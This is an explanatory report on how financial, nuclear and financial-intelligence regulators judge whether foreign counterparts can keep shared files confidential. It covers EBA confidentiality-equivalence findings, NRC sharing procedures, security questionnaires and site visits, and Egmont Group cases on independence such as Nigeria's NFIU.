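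### China's National Financial Regulatory Administration

The same guidelines list China's National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which supervises banks and insurers, as equivalent. Article 11 of China's banking supervision law requires the regulator's staff to keep the secrets of the banks they supervise. It also requires the regulator to arrange for confidentiality when it exchanges supervisory information with foreign counterparts. Article 43 sets penalties for staff who leak commercial secrets, including criminal penalties in serious cases. China's Civil Servant Law adds a general duty to protect state and work secrets. Separate measures cover seconded and contract personnel.

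Most of the detail of the Chinese regime seems to be in the Administrative Rules on Professional Secrecy and Confidentiality, which EBA cites under all four principles and again for penalties. The FCA's regime is based mainly on an Act of Parliament. Administrative rules are usually easier to change than a statute, so a sender relying on the Chinese regime has more reason to ask for prompt notice of amendments, much as FDA does in its confidentiality commitments.

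The citations on disclosure need the closest reading. One is Article 54 of the Criminal Procedure Law, which lets courts, prosecutors and police collect evidence from organisations and requires them to keep trade secrets in it confidential. This resembles the European exception for criminal cases. Another is Article 6 of the tax collection law, which provides for information-sharing between the tax authorities and other parts of government, although tax authorities are not on EBA's list of permitted recipients. The article may be too general to cover supervisory files, or other Chinese rules may exclude them. EBA evidently still concluded that the regime was equivalent, but it has not published its reasoning, so a supervisor worried about disclosure to tax officials would have to ask the NFRA directly.

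The finding also carries over from an earlier assessment. China created the NFRA on 18 May 2023 to succeed the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission, which EBA had already assessed. EBA (2024) upheld the earlier result after the NFRA confirmed that the secrecy regime was still in place. The legal provisions in the 2025 table are the same as those in the 2022 table, apart from the agency's new name in the titles of some internal rules. In a cover note to its *Guidelines amending Guidelines EBA/GL/2022/04 on the equivalence of confidentiality regimes*, Banco de España called the Chinese entry "a mere change of name".

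It was reasonable to rely on the earlier finding about the statutes, because an old law can apply unchanged to a new agency. But a reorganisation can change who has access to files and which officials the regulator answers to, and the only published evidence on these points is the NFRA's own confirmation. A sender with valuable information would want more evidence, such as a current organisation chart and the text of the renamed rules.

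The December 2025 guidelines give two different scopes for this finding. The background text says the NFRA's regime is equivalent under four directives, including those on payment services and anti-money-laundering. The table marks it as assessed under only two, on bank supervision and on failing banks. The table is the better guide because it agrees with EBA's 2024 statement, and the operative part of the guidelines directs national authorities to the annex that contains it. If EBA had extended the finding to two more areas of law, it would probably also have added new citations.

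The difference matters in practice because the directives' requirements differ. Under the anti-money-laundering directive, for example, agreements with foreign authorities must be reciprocal, and information may go to bodies that investigate terrorist financing. An EU anti-money-laundering supervisor that relied on the background text might send the NFRA a file for which nobody had checked the Chinese rules. The EBA should correct the text. Until it does, a cautious supervisor would treat the finding as covering only two directives.

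### What an equivalence finding leaves open

The EBA gave the FCA and the NFRA the same one-word verdict, which reflects only a comparison of their written secrecy rules with the EU's. Its published table has columns for the four principles, penalties and the overall result, but none for computer security or independence. A regulator could therefore pass while storing files on a badly protected server, or while its head took instructions from a minister.

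Both subjects do come up briefly. Under the directive on failing banks, authorities are expected to have internal rules that keep confidential information among the people directly involved in a case. The entry for Japan's Financial Services Agency cites the agency's information security policy, but as evidence of limits on use, and the table doesn't record whether anyone checked that staff follow the policy. Peru's entry lists a decree on the national intelligence system among the limits on disclosure, but China's lists no intelligence law, so a sender has to find out for itself what other agencies could demand under such a law.

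A finding also does not settle whether an authority should join a supervisory college. EBA explicitly leaves that question out, along with whether an EU supervisor needs a cooperation agreement with the authority at all. A foreign supervisor might have a strong secrecy law but oversee only a tiny branch of the bank. Under the directive, foreign supervisors may join "where appropriate", so the college has to judge what each would contribute as well as whether it can protect confidential information.

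Mondaq's *EBA publishes updated methodology on regulatory equivalence of third countries* explains that the EBA assesses a country's regulatory and supervisory framework separately from its confidentiality regime. The two results often differ. A register that the EBA (2025) updated in October covers 27 jurisdictions whose banking rules the EU treats as equivalent for at least some purposes. Ten of them, including New Zealand, India and Saudi Arabia, had no authority with a positive secrecy finding.

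Each finding covers a particular agency, as FDA's certifications do. The register lists 17 American authorities, including each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, but only one state banking regulator, New York's. An EU supervisor that wanted to send a file to a regulator in another US state would have to make its own assessment of that regulator's secrecy law.

Laws also change after EBA has read them. Serbia replaced three articles of its banking law that EBA had relied on, and the 2025 guidelines now cite the current provisions. Publishing the citations makes such changes easier to notice, because any lawyer in the country can see that an article no longer exists. This is an advantage over FDA's certifications, because most of their supporting documents don't identify the foreign law. Changes can still be missed, though. The October 2025 register still named the Chinese commission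 that the NFRA had replaced more than two years earlier.

Banks had little say in the 2025 guidelines. EBA held no public consultation because, it said, the guidelines concern dealings between authorities and have no direct impact on financial institutions. It consulted its Banking Stakeholder Group on 26 November, received no comments, and published the guidelines less than four weeks later. The decision is defensible because the guidelines impose no duties on banks, but the authorities would be sharing the banks' confidential information. A bank with operations in a country may also know things about how officials there handle files that EBA couldn't learn from the statute. EBA could invite that kind of evidence in confidence without letting banks veto a finding.

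### Has EBA ever refused or removed an authority?

There is no published case of either. Every authority on the first list in 2015 has kept its finding, and the EBA has since added others. Mondaq's *European Banking Authority updates recommendations on equivalence of non-EU confidentiality regimes* reported three additions in 2018, from Guernsey, Uruguay and South Korea. New York's regulator followed in 2020. The EBA replaced the whole document in 2022 without changing the substance of the existing content.

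EBA publishes only positive findings, so the absence of published refusals does not show that every authority passes. In the October 2025 register, a dash could mean that an authority failed, that EBA had not finished assessing it, or that it never applied. Some authorities may also have changed their laws during the assessment and then passed. The method would have worked well in those cases, but the published findings would not show it.

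A regulator's absence from EBA's list may be weak evidence about its secrecy law, as Britain's case shows. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority were among the supervisors that applied the 2015 list. Once Britain had left the EU, they needed findings of their own, which EBA did not publish until almost six years after Brexit. In the meantime, the list included Albania's central bank but neither British agency. EBA has not explained the delay, but it is not plausible that British secrecy law had suddenly become inadequate.

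How a country would be removed from the list is even less clear. EBA's *Recommendation on the equivalence of confidentiality regimes* can be updated when new information becomes available, which would presumably allow EBA to withdraw a finding. The published guidelines contain no procedure for withdrawal, no expiry date and no schedule for reassessment. If a listed country repealed its secrecy law, an EU supervisor would have to stop relying on the list before EBA had amended it.

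There are decent reasons to keep refusals quiet. Publicity could embarrass a regulator whose legislature is to blame, and might discourage others from applying. But it also leaves outsiders unable to tell how demanding the test is, because a list with no known failures could mean either that weak candidates avoid a strict test or that the test is too lenient for anyone to fail. EBA could give outsiders a better idea without naming anyone by publishing how many assessments it had begun, completed and ended without a positive finding.

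### Screening an applicant once for everyone

Securities and insurance supervisors share the work of assessment more fully. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) each have a multilateral memorandum on exchanging information. An applicant goes through one screening on behalf of all members and, once admitted, can cooperate with any of them on the same terms.

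If 50 regulators each assessed the other 49, they would need 2,450 assessments, while a common screening would need only 50. Small regulators benefit most, as they rarely have lawyers who can read Korean or Portuguese banking law. An applicant also has a stronger reason to reform its law when a single decision gives it access to every member.

The drawback of a shared assessment is that one mistake exposes every member, whereas with separate assessments another regulator might have caught it. The common standard may also fall below what a member's own law requires. FDA, for example, could not replace the Commissioner's certification with a committee's approval, though it could use the committee's legal analysis as evidence. EBA's system is a compromise in which national authorities share one reading of the law but remain responsible for their own opinions.

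The analysis of secrecy law is probably the part of the assessment best suited to sharing among regulators, because the statute reads the same whoever sends the file. The security a file needs, however, depends on its contents and on who might try to steal it.

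## Checking security in practice

A counterpart with a strong secrecy law may still leave confidential files unsecured. To find out how it protects information in practice, a sender can ask for a written description, send a questionnaire, read its internal documents, use a review by other regulators, or visit its offices. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, and the cost rises too.

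How much checking is worthwhile depends on the information being shared. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, divides the information it sends abroad into three categories and requires more steps for the more dangerous ones. Most technical information is unclassified and is shared under bilateral arrangements. Safeguards Information, which could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant, needs approval from the Commission, the panel that heads the agency. Classified information also needs an agreement specifically for classified exchanges. But most of the added steps determine who approves a transfer, and few test the foreign regulator's security.

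### Unclassified technical information

The NRC has arrangements with 50 countries, with Euratom (the European atomic energy body) and with Taiwan's representative office. It had 35 arrangements in July 2000, when the head of its international office described the programme to the Commission. Five to eight came up for renewal each year, and Lee (2000), in *OIP-Administered International Arrangements and Letters of Agreement*, called most renewals "fairly routine".

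NRC staff drafted a text that included any provisions the government had adopted since the last signature, then sent it to the partner country and the rest of the US government for comment. The State Department ran a review that could involve more than 25 agencies and desks. Staff notified the Commission, and the chairman signed. Lee described no step in which anyone examined how the partner stored documents or who could read them. Even the signing gave nobody a reason to see the partner's offices, because it usually took place when the partner visited the NRC or at an annual conference in Vienna.

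When renewals stalled, the cause was usually something other than security. The programme stopped for six months in 1990 and 1991 because the US government wanted tighter clauses on intellectual property. France's arrangement lapsed in 1995, and in 2000 France still refused to accept any such clause. NRC staff kept exchanging information with the French anyway because France was such an important partner. A signed arrangement is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the foreign regulator's security, and the NRC doesn't necessarily distrust a regulator that lacks one.

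The arrangements do contain rules on handling documents. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2020) between the NRC and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the sender marks every page of a proprietary document and the recipient makes sure the marking appears on every copy. If the sender forgets, it supplies marked replacements and the recipient tries to collect the unmarked copies. A contractor may see the document only if the sender has consented in writing, the contractor has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the recipient has recorded why the contractor needs it. A regulator that breaks the rules is expected to tell the other promptly.

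Following these rules should also leave the recipient with useful evidence in the form of signed agreements and recorded reasons. The memorandum gives neither regulator a right to see the other's records or inspect its offices, but it provides for periodic meetings to review the exchange, which would be a natural time to ask for a sample of these records.

Light checking is defensible for much of this material. The arrangements exist partly so that regulators can warn each other about accidents and faulty equipment, and a security review before each message could delay an urgent warning. The case for light checking is weaker for trade secrets. The NRC and ONR can impose extra restrictions case by case, but these work only if the recipient can enforce them.

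### Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information includes a plant's guard procedures, the location of vital equipment, and security weaknesses that the operator has not yet fixed. It is not classified, so an American can see it for work without a security clearance. That person ordinarily has to pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check.

A directive from NRC (2014) sets out the steps for sharing it with a foreign regulator:

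1. The regulator, which must already have an arrangement with the NRC, requests the information.
2. The director of the NRC's international office decides whether sharing it would bring a net advantage.
3. The office and the relevant technical staff assess whether the regulator needs to know it.
4. The office asks the Commission for permission, listing the information, the recipient, the timing and the result of the net-advantage decision.
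5. Before visiting foreign officials see the information, their government assures the NRC that they are qualified to receive and protect it.
6. NRC staff brief the recipients on how sensitive the information is and what American law requires.

For five years after the Commission approves a foreign regulator, staff can meet further requests from that regulator by notifying the Commission each time. The approval does not cover assessments of what an aircraft would do to a plant, which need permission in every case. It also excludes information about the kind of attack plants must be able to resist.

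Only the fifth step provides evidence about protection, and that evidence comes from the government that wants the file. It concerns the officials rather than their buildings or computers. The briefing covers the NRC's security requirements, so the NRC doesn't learn from it how secure the visitors' own offices are.

The NRC is stricter with American outsiders, such as equipment vendors or members of the public who take part in a licensing case, than with foreign regulators. The outsiders must read Safeguards Information on NRC property, under direct observation, and may not copy it or take it away without approval. Documents can go abroad through government mail channels or approved electronic systems, but the NRC cannot watch anyone read them there.

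There are reasons to treat foreign regulators differently, since they are public bodies with their own security staff and their governments are better placed than the FBI to vet them. The directive also exempts some officials from the usual checks, including foreign emergency planners whom the Commission has approved. It denies these officials access if there is any indication that they would be unwilling or unable to protect the information, but this safeguard works only if someone looks for such indications.

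### Classified information

The NRC's procedures for classified information go back to the 1970s, when West Germany and Italy each asked for copies of classified documents on safeguards, physical security and preventing sabotage, and for meetings to discuss them. The NRC wanted similar information from other countries, and on 9 February 1978 the director of its international office proposed a way to exchange it. The procedures in *Transfer of Classified Non-Military Information to Foreign Governments by NRC* (Shea, 1978) followed a presidential directive from 1958.

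An NRC official first had to find that the transfer would be a net advantage to US national security. The recipient government had to agree to four things:

- not to pass the information to a third party without approval
- to give it "substantially the same degree of protection" as the sender did
- to use it only for the agreed purpose
- to respect any patents, copyrights or trade secrets in it.

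The NRC's security division then confirmed that the two governments had an agreement covering classified information, and drafted another agreement for the first transfer to each foreign agency. The NRC's executive director could sign only after finding that the recipient government had appropriate provisions for protecting the information. Security staff reviewed every document before it left, and normally expected to hand it over at the recipient's embassy.

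The executive director's finding was the closest these procedures came to a security test, but Shea did not specify what evidence the finding required. Congress later left FDA to decide a similar question, namely what would demonstrate a regulator's ability to protect confidential information.

The net-advantage finding weighs benefits against risks, so an official could reasonably conclude that a transfer was worthwhile even though the recipient's security was poor. A sender that wants security to be a pass-or-fail test has to make a separate finding on it.

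Officials could also waive some of the recipient's promises, including the promise of equivalent protection. Under the 1958 directive, they had to bear in mind that a waiver removed the "principal means" of ensuring that the recipient would safeguard the information. They could not waive the promise to respect patents and trade secrets. Shea expected waivers to be rare and wanted the Commission to agree to each one.

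The basic structure has lasted. A directive from NRC (2023) still lists Shea's paper among its references, and NRC's *Volume 12*, an index of security directives, showed that directive as active in February 2025. The index also showed the 2014 directive on Safeguards Information as active, although that directive's printed expiry date was June 2019.

The main change since 1978 is that the Commission has more control. Under Shea's proposal, staff only had to inform the Commission before signing a new exchange agreement. The Commission now approves the first request to exchange classified information with a foreign body, as well as any waivers. The directive cites papers on proposed classified exchanges with Britain in 2004 and 2010, so even proposals involving a very close ally have gone to the Commission. The NRC now also covers transfers to international organisations, which the 1978 procedures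 excluded.

Approval by senior officials makes a careless transfer less likely, but those officials may know less about the counterpart than the staff who deal with it every month. They need a report on the counterpart's security as well as a memo on the benefits of sharing.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists the five ways to gather that evidence. The costs are rough estimates and depend heavily on how much the sender already knows.

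| Method | What the sender receives | What it can miss | Cost to the sender | Cost to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | A promise or a summary of security measures | Problems the counterpart doesn't know about or would rather not mention | A letter and some legal advice | A letter and some legal advice |
| Questionnaire | Specific answers, comparable between countries | Answers that are wrong or out of date | Drafting questions and reading replies | Staff time, often from several departments |
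| Document review | Policies, logs and audit reports | Bad habits that leave no record, and documents the counterpart holds back | Translators and security specialists | Collecting sensitive papers and deciding what to release |
| Peer review | Findings by specialists from other countries | Anything outside the scope of the review | Little if a review already exists | Hosting a team, and possible embarrassment |
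| Site visit | Direct observation and interviews with staff | What happens when visitors aren't there | Travel and specialists' time | Opening its offices and revealing weak points |

The sender may still be right to start with a weaker method, such as a questionnaire, because the results can show what to check next. A visitor who has read the answers can spend the visit on the least convincing ones.

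### Self-descriptions and questionnaires

A self-description can be very short. In 1976 an official of the Energy Research and Development Administration, then the federal agency for energy research, described its practice in a letter to the NRC, which Shea attached to his paper. Before technical discussions with another country, the agency sent four principles almost identical to the promises in Shea's list. The foreign recipient replied in writing that his government accepted them.

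Such a letter commits the government and gives the sender a commitment to cite if confidentiality is breached. But the person who signs it may never have seen where the files are kept. Adding detail, as in ANVISA's commitment to FDA, helps somewhat. It would also help if the head of security signed alongside the head of the agency, since the head of security is more likely to know if a statement is false.

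A questionnaire is better because it covers things the counterpart might not have thought to mention. The wording matters because almost any agency will say yes if asked whether it stores files securely, but it has to give a date if asked when it last changed the combination on a safe. The sender can find good questions in its own security manual. The first column below comes from the NRC's rules for Safeguards Information, and the other two contain suggestions for turning those rules into a questionnaire.

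| What the NRC requires of its own staff | A question for the counterpart | A record that would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lock unattended documents in an approved container | Where is the file when nobody is reading it? | The security office's approval of the container |
| Change the combination when someone no longer needs access, after a suspected disclosure, and at least every three years | When did you last change it, and why? | A log of changes |
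| Disable accounts on the secure document system after 90 days without use | How many accounts can open the file, and when did each last do so? | An access list and login records |
| Do not use the documents for working from home | Can anyone open the file remotely? | System settings |
| Report unauthorised releases to a central contact | How many releases did staff report in the past five years? | An incident register |
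| Shred paper into pieces no wider than a quarter of an inch | How would you show that our file no longer exists? | A destruction record |

The NRC itself would have difficulty with the last row, because its rules do not require destruction records for Safeguards Information. A foreign regulator that asked the NRC for such a record might not get one, even if staff had shredded the file properly. A sender should therefore answer its own questionnaire before sending it out. Doing so shows which questions even a competent agency would struggle to answer, and prepares the sender for similar questions from a counterpart.

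A counterpart can give false answers to a questionnaire. Deliberate lies are probably less common than answers from a central office that describe what the rules require rather than what staff do. Asking for a date, a number or a name makes this mistake less likely, and asking for a record makes it easier to catch.

### Reading the counterpart's records

A counterpart's logs, incident registers and audits are more useful to a sender than its security policy because they describe what has happened. Many senders start their document review with the policy. It is worth reading, but it is another set of rules, so it adds little to what they learned from the secrecy law.

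An audit by someone outside the security office is especially valuable. The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, audited the agency's protection of Safeguards Information in 2012. The NRC directive that followed included a single contact for reporting releases, clearer responsibility for the system that tracks them, and guidance on giving outsiders access. A foreign regulator that had read only the earlier rules could easily have missed the need for these changes. The audit might still have reassured that regulator, because it showed that someone was looking for problems and that the agency acted on the findings.

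The sender needs to know who carried out an audit, how much they examined and whether the agency fixed what they found. An audit with no criticisms is not necessarily better than one with several. The same problem appearing in three successive audits is a much worse sign than a long list of problems that the agency has since resolved.

Counterparts have a good reason to withhold some of this material. The NRC treats information about unfixed weaknesses in a nuclear plant's security as Safeguards Information, and a foreign regulator may be just as protective of information about its own weaknesses. It could offer a list of recommendations and the dates it completed them, without the technical details. Or it could let the sender read the full report in its offices, which requires a trip but keeps any copy from leaving the country.

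Document reviews are also expensive when the records are in another language. Translating a security policy is fairly easy, but telling whether a server log shows normal use may require a specialist. Smaller regulators might sensibly pick a few records at random and examine them thoroughly.

### Shared reactor reviews

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, has been encouraging regulators to use each other's reviews of new reactors. According to its *Guidelines for Documenting Leveraged Information*, the technical document TECDOC-2105 outlines the administrative arrangements that regulators need before sharing files, including the types of agreement for sharing proprietary data and information subject to export controls. The guidelines are part of a toolkit that the IAEA published in 2026. According to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation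 (ONR, 2026), the toolkit draws on British practices, such as how ONR records its use of other regulators' work when it assesses reactor designs.

The IAEA recommends that the regulators settle several practical matters in advance:

- who will have access to the information inside the recipient's organisation
- what the recipient may publish, and whether the sender or the reactor's designer will see the text first
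- whether the transfer needs an export licence
- how the two countries' rules on security levels and archiving differ.

A sender can easily forget to ask about archiving. A regulator may keep shared files on a restricted internal site while it is assessing a reactor, but the IAEA notes that the regulator usually has to archive the information at national level once it issues a licence or decision. The files may then pass to a body that the sender never examined, with different staff and access rules.

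A list of authorised users is also useful, but it may not match who actually has access. The recommended practices do not include asking the recipient for evidence about its computer systems, so a sender that followed them carefully would have a clear agreement but know little about whether an intruder could copy the file.

Under the guidelines, the regulator receiving a review does most of the checking. It records why it chose the regulator that carried out the review, compares their legal frameworks, and judges the quality of the information, because it will rely on the review when deciding whether a reactor is safe. The sender faces a different risk, that the recipient will fail to protect confidential information, so it has to add its own security check.

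The recipient's records can add to that risk. The IAEA wants a regulator to document shared information well enough that it won't need further help from the sender, and to keep most of the detailed reasoning in internal files. The regulator may therefore copy parts of one engineering report into comparison tables, requests for information and quality assessments, which a security check of the report alone would miss.

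In the guidelines, the IAEA suggests choosing a regulator to learn from by looking at the results of its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, which sends teams of foreign specialists to examine a country's nuclear regulator. A sender can use those results too, but with care, because the missions mainly concern how well the regulator oversees safety. A favourable report suggests that the organisation is competent and willing to let outsiders examine it, but doesn't show that it can protect another country's files.

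A peer review designed around confidentiality would be much more useful. Several regulators could send specialists to examine an agency's security together and share the findings, so the agency wouldn't have to host each regulator separately. Reviewers may be reluctant to criticise an agency whose officials will later review their own, so they need agreed criteria and a way to record disagreement. Each regulator would still have to decide whether the agency's security was good enough for the files that regulator planned to share.

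### Going to look

American embassies have long checked foreign governments' security in person. In January 1974 the President directed embassy staff to impress on host governments the need to protect classified material the United States shared with them. The State Department's manual, which Shea attached to his 1978 paper, left each ambassador to decide whether a security survey was needed. The ambassador was to consider, among other things, how much classified information the country received and whether the embassy or a team from Washington had already assessed its system. The embassy also decided how thorough and frequent the surveys should be, based on how much care the host government had shown.

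The manual suggested an outline for a survey. It began with the country's laws and procedures, how it handled security violations, and the attitudes of officials and the public. It then covered:

- clearances for civilian and military staff
- security training
- storage, buildings and the surrounding area
- how officials classified, distributed and accounted for documents, and how they communicated
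- security at private companies, and how far the government controlled it.

This outline is better than one might expect from the 1970s. It covers things a visitor can't learn from a statute, such as whether officials take violations seriously, as well as private companies, which still matter because regulators hire contractors and engineers. A modern version would need much more on computers, including who administers the systems, whether the agency would notice someone copying a large file, and where it keeps backups.

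The NRC's 1978 procedures required staff to consult the State Department about whether a transfer was in the national interest, but didn't require a survey beforehand. The consultation gave the NRC an opportunity to ask what the embassy had found. Other regulators could do the same. Using embassy staff who are already in the country saves much of the cost, though diplomats may need a specialist's help to judge the security of a computer network.

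A visit lets the sender check whether what it has read about the counterpart's security is true. One good test is to pick, on the day, a document that the sender supplied a year earlier and ask the counterpart to trace it. This is harder to prepare for than a tour of the server room. Staff should be able to show when the document arrived, where it is now, who has opened it, and whether anyone made copies. The visitors can also talk to junior officials, who often know which rules staff ignore.

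Even a good visit can miss serious weaknesses. The counterpart may tidy up beforehand, and visitors are unlikely to discover that an intelligence service can read its files or that a trusted employee is selling them. Visitors may also learn enough about the building to become a security risk themselves, so the counterpart will want to vet them and may not show them everything. If it refuses to show them anything, it may be protecting other countries' secrets, but the sender will have to decide without the evidence a visit would have provided.

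### Letting the counterpart read without keeping a copy

If a full security check would cost too much or the host won't allow one, the sender can keep the file and let the counterpart's officials read it. Under the NRC's rule for American outsiders, the document stays in the building and someone watches the reader, so the security of the reader's own office hardly matters. The NRC could offer the same arrangement to foreign visitors, who already come to its offices for meetings, or it could send an official abroad with the file.

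The IAEA mentions disputes in which a regulator has agreed to provide information to a foreign regulator, but the reactor's vendor wants the foreign regulator to have access to it without owning it. A read-only online system is one possible compromise, although someone could still photograph the screen.

The drawback of read-only access is that regulators often need to keep the evidence for their decisions. If a court asks a regulator why it approved a reactor five years earlier, citing a foreign document it read but could not keep is a weak answer. Read-only access is also hard to reconcile with the IAEA's advice that a recipient should be able to manage without further help from the sender. It is therefore best for deciding whether a problem exists, or for checking one sensitive detail, while the recipient relies on a less sensitive summary for its permanent record.

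It also doesn't stop readers from remembering or repeating what they read. The sender still has to trust the visiting officials, so vetting and a legal duty of secrecy remain necessary. The NRC also writes individual security plans for foreign regulators' staff who spend months inside the agency.

### When to check again

The NRC's bilateral arrangements have the same five-year limit as its approvals to share Safeguards Information. According to Lee, the Commission reaffirmed that limit in 1980 so that staff could review the terms and account for policy changes.

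Five years is a reasonable interval for reviewing the wording of an agreement but a long time for computer security. An agency might replace its whole network in that time and lose everyone who understood the old one. Checking every partner each year would be impractical for a regulator with 50 of them, so it makes more sense to set a fixed date for the next check and agree on events that trigger an earlier one. These should include a partner moving files to a new system, hiring a new computer contractor, merging with another agency or suffering a breach.

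The sender will hear about most of these events only if the counterpart reports them. The notice clauses in existing agreements mostly cover legal changes, breaches and commitments an agency can no longer meet, and an agency could install a badly designed system without realising that any of them applied. A requirement to report major changes in systems and staff would take very little effort and would let the sender ask questions before sending its next file.

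## Testing independence from the rest of the government

A government can take confidential files from its own regulator even when the regulator has a sound secrecy law and well-protected computers. In September 2019, consultants finished testing the computer systems of the Vatican's financial watchdog, the Financial Information Authority (AIF), and reported no high-risk vulnerabilities. On 1 October, Vatican police searched AIF's offices and took documents and computers. According to Council of Europe evaluators, some of this material contained information that five other European countries had sent AIF in confidence.

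The police had a warrant, so they did not have to defeat AIF's security measures. Elsewhere, a minister might get a similar file by threatening to dismiss the regulator's head, or a company might get one by offering an official a job.

The best evidence about this risk comes from financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, analyse them and pass the results to police and prosecutors. They exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network founded in 1995, and its private communications system, the Egmont Secure Web. A unit may use information from another unit only for its own analysis, unless the sender agrees to another use. Most units are not regulators in the ordinary sense, but they too have to keep foreign secrets from the rest of their governments. Egmont has also publicly suspended members for failing to show their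 independence, whereas there is no published case of the EBA removing an authority from its list.

### The signs of independence

The Egmont Group's *Understanding FIU Operational Independence and Autonomy* (2018) describes a 2014 complaint that arose after a financial intelligence unit sent intelligence to a foreign counterpart and the president of the counterpart's country disclosed it in public. The counterpart was under the direct authority of the Attorney General, and its own documents showed that it had given him or her the intelligence. The counterpart blamed an employee, who it believed had passed the file to her husband, a member of the president's staff, but either explanation would worry a sender. Egmont recommended changing the law to free the counterpart from the Attorney General, and threatened suspension when it saw too little progress.

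The 2018 paper was only guidance, but much of it is now binding. The Egmont Group's charter (2025) contains 18 requirements for an independent unit. The table adapts them for a sender assessing any kind of regulator and adds a question about staff who leave for industry.

| Question | Reassuring evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | A documented appointment on merit, a fixed term, and dismissal only for stated failings | A minister can remove the head without giving a reason |
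| Who controls the money? | The agency decides how to spend its budget | Another body must approve each new employee or computer |
| Who shares its systems and offices? | Separate servers, and rooms that only its own staff can enter | A parent ministry's technicians can open its files |
| What can it refuse? | Records of requests it has turned down | A board or ministry can order it to hand over a case file |
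| Where do its staff come from, and where do they go? | It chooses its own staff and restricts moves to companies they oversaw | Other agencies assign people to it, or senior staff often leave for regulated companies |

A government can put pressure on an agency's head without formally dismissing them. According to AML Intelligence's *Egmont Group under fire for failing to back country FIU heads*, a trade-press article, at least eight FIU heads had their terms cut short or their reappointment stalled within two years. Stalling a reappointment is convenient for a minister because it doesn't require stating any grounds. An assessor should ask when the head's term ends and who decides on the next one. Egmont also wants legal protection for staff who act in good faith, since opponents could otherwise use lawsuits to obstruct their work.

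Control over even small expenses, such as travel, can affect a financial intelligence unit's independence. Egmont's charter gives a unit the authority to decide when and where its staff travel, within its budget and any approval rules. A parent agency that refuses every trip can keep a unit from meeting the foreign partners whose information it needs.

Shared computer systems are a more direct danger. Many units are part of a central bank, police force or ministry, which Egmont allows. But the unit must control who can see its data, including paper files, and the parent agency must not have access. A sender can ask for the list of people with administrator rights and check who employs them.

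The best evidence that a regulator can refuse a ministry's request is that it has done so. A sender could ask when the regulator last refused one and what happened afterwards. If it has never refused a request, the requests may all have been reasonable, or its officials may have been afraid to refuse. The sender would need to see a few of the requests to tell which.

An independent regulator can still be subject to oversight. A parliament can examine how an agency spends its money and how well it does its job without reading case files. But the 2018 paper warns that boards and committees have used oversight as a pretext for demanding sensitive operational information. The paper also reviewed evaluations of 50 countries and found that evaluators had worried about the broad powers of some boards but had no evidence that any board had interfered. Such powers are a reason to ask more questions,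 though probably not enough on their own to fail a regulator.

Influence from industry gets less attention. Egmont's charter forbids undue influence by industry and requires units to ensure the integrity of their staff, but none of the 18 requirements restricts where staff may work after they leave. This omission is serious for a drug or nuclear regulator, because the companies it oversees often compete with the company whose secrets it receives. A duty of secrecy that continues after employment helps, but it is hard to enforce against a former official who uses what he remembers without showing anyone a document. Officials who hope for a job in industry may also be too helpful to a company while still in office.

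Finally, Egmont requires assessors to examine how an agency's structure works in practice, because a structure that once caused no problems can fail when different people run it. Assessors therefore have to look at past disputes as well as organisation charts.

### Nigeria's unit and its host agency

The Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit (NFIU) used to be part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), a law-enforcement agency. The EFCC's founding act named the EFCC itself as the country's financial intelligence unit. The NFIU handled the foreign intelligence but had no clear legal basis for keeping it from the EFCC.

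Egmont's 2018 paper describes an unnamed case that is very probably Nigeria's. Egmont heard that local law-enforcement officers had stopped the head of a unit from entering its premises. The officers had also allegedly gone into the unit's database to destroy information about important corruption and terrorism cases. Egmont's chair used emergency powers to disconnect the unit from the secure web. A fact-finding mission then reported that the host agency had significant control over the unit's budget, administration and staff, and was concerned that the unit might have given the agency intelligence from abroad without the senders' consent. Egmont later reconnected the unit but kept the case open.

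The EFCC disputed the allegations. In *Magu Inaugurates Committee to Reposition NFIU* (2017), it blamed a petition from a former NFIU director, who it said was bitter about her dismissal and had invented a siege of the unit. It said Egmont had investigated her claim and found it false. But by the EFCC's own account, the petition also led Egmont to review whether the NFIU met all its membership requirements, and that review exposed a weakness in the law.

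The heads of Egmont's member units suspended the NFIU on 5 July 2017, at a meeting in Macao. The Egmont Group (2017) gave two reasons: the NFIU had repeatedly failed to address concerns about how it protected confidential information, including information from foreign units, and its independence from the EFCC was legally unclear. TheCable reported in *Buhari's anti-graft war suffers massive setback* that constant leaks of intelligence to the Nigerian media had also worried Egmont. The suspension excluded the NFIU from all Egmont events and activities.

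According to a news agency report in BusinessDay, Egmont made three demands in a letter that its members discussed in March 2018. Nigeria had to guarantee the NFIU's autonomy in law, protect intelligence received through the secure web, and report on progress in time for a meeting on 1 June.

Nigerian accounts differ on how separate the NFIU had to be from the EFCC. The EFCC said Egmont would accept an autonomous unit inside the EFCC if the unit had its own funds and controlled its own staff. Nairametrics' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* reported that Egmont also wanted the unit to move to different premises. The EFCC was probably right about the legal minimum, because Egmont's rules let a unit operate within a larger agency. But the National Assembly went further, and on 5 March 2018 it passed a bill to give the NFIU full autonomy and move it to the central bank.

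A change in the law was necessary because a host agency can usually repeal its own rules, so they give the unit little protection from the host. In the unnamed case, the host had issued rules that emphasised the unit's independence, but Egmont judged them insufficient.

Realnews' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018) quoted a supporter of the new law who said that an Egmont mission had also made an unscheduled visit to the NFIU's Abuja office that September and inspected its facilities. Later that month, the heads of the member units met in Sydney and decided that the new law had resolved the problems. The Egmont Group (2018) announced that the NFIU again had full membership rights, nearly 15 months after its suspension.

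At the same meeting, the heads suspended El Salvador's unit, also over its independence. They acknowledged that the unit was trying to fix the problem through legislation but concluded that its independence was still not assured. The suspension ended in 2019, according to the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs' Statement* (2019). A sender could sensibly do the same and give no credit for a bill until it becomes law.

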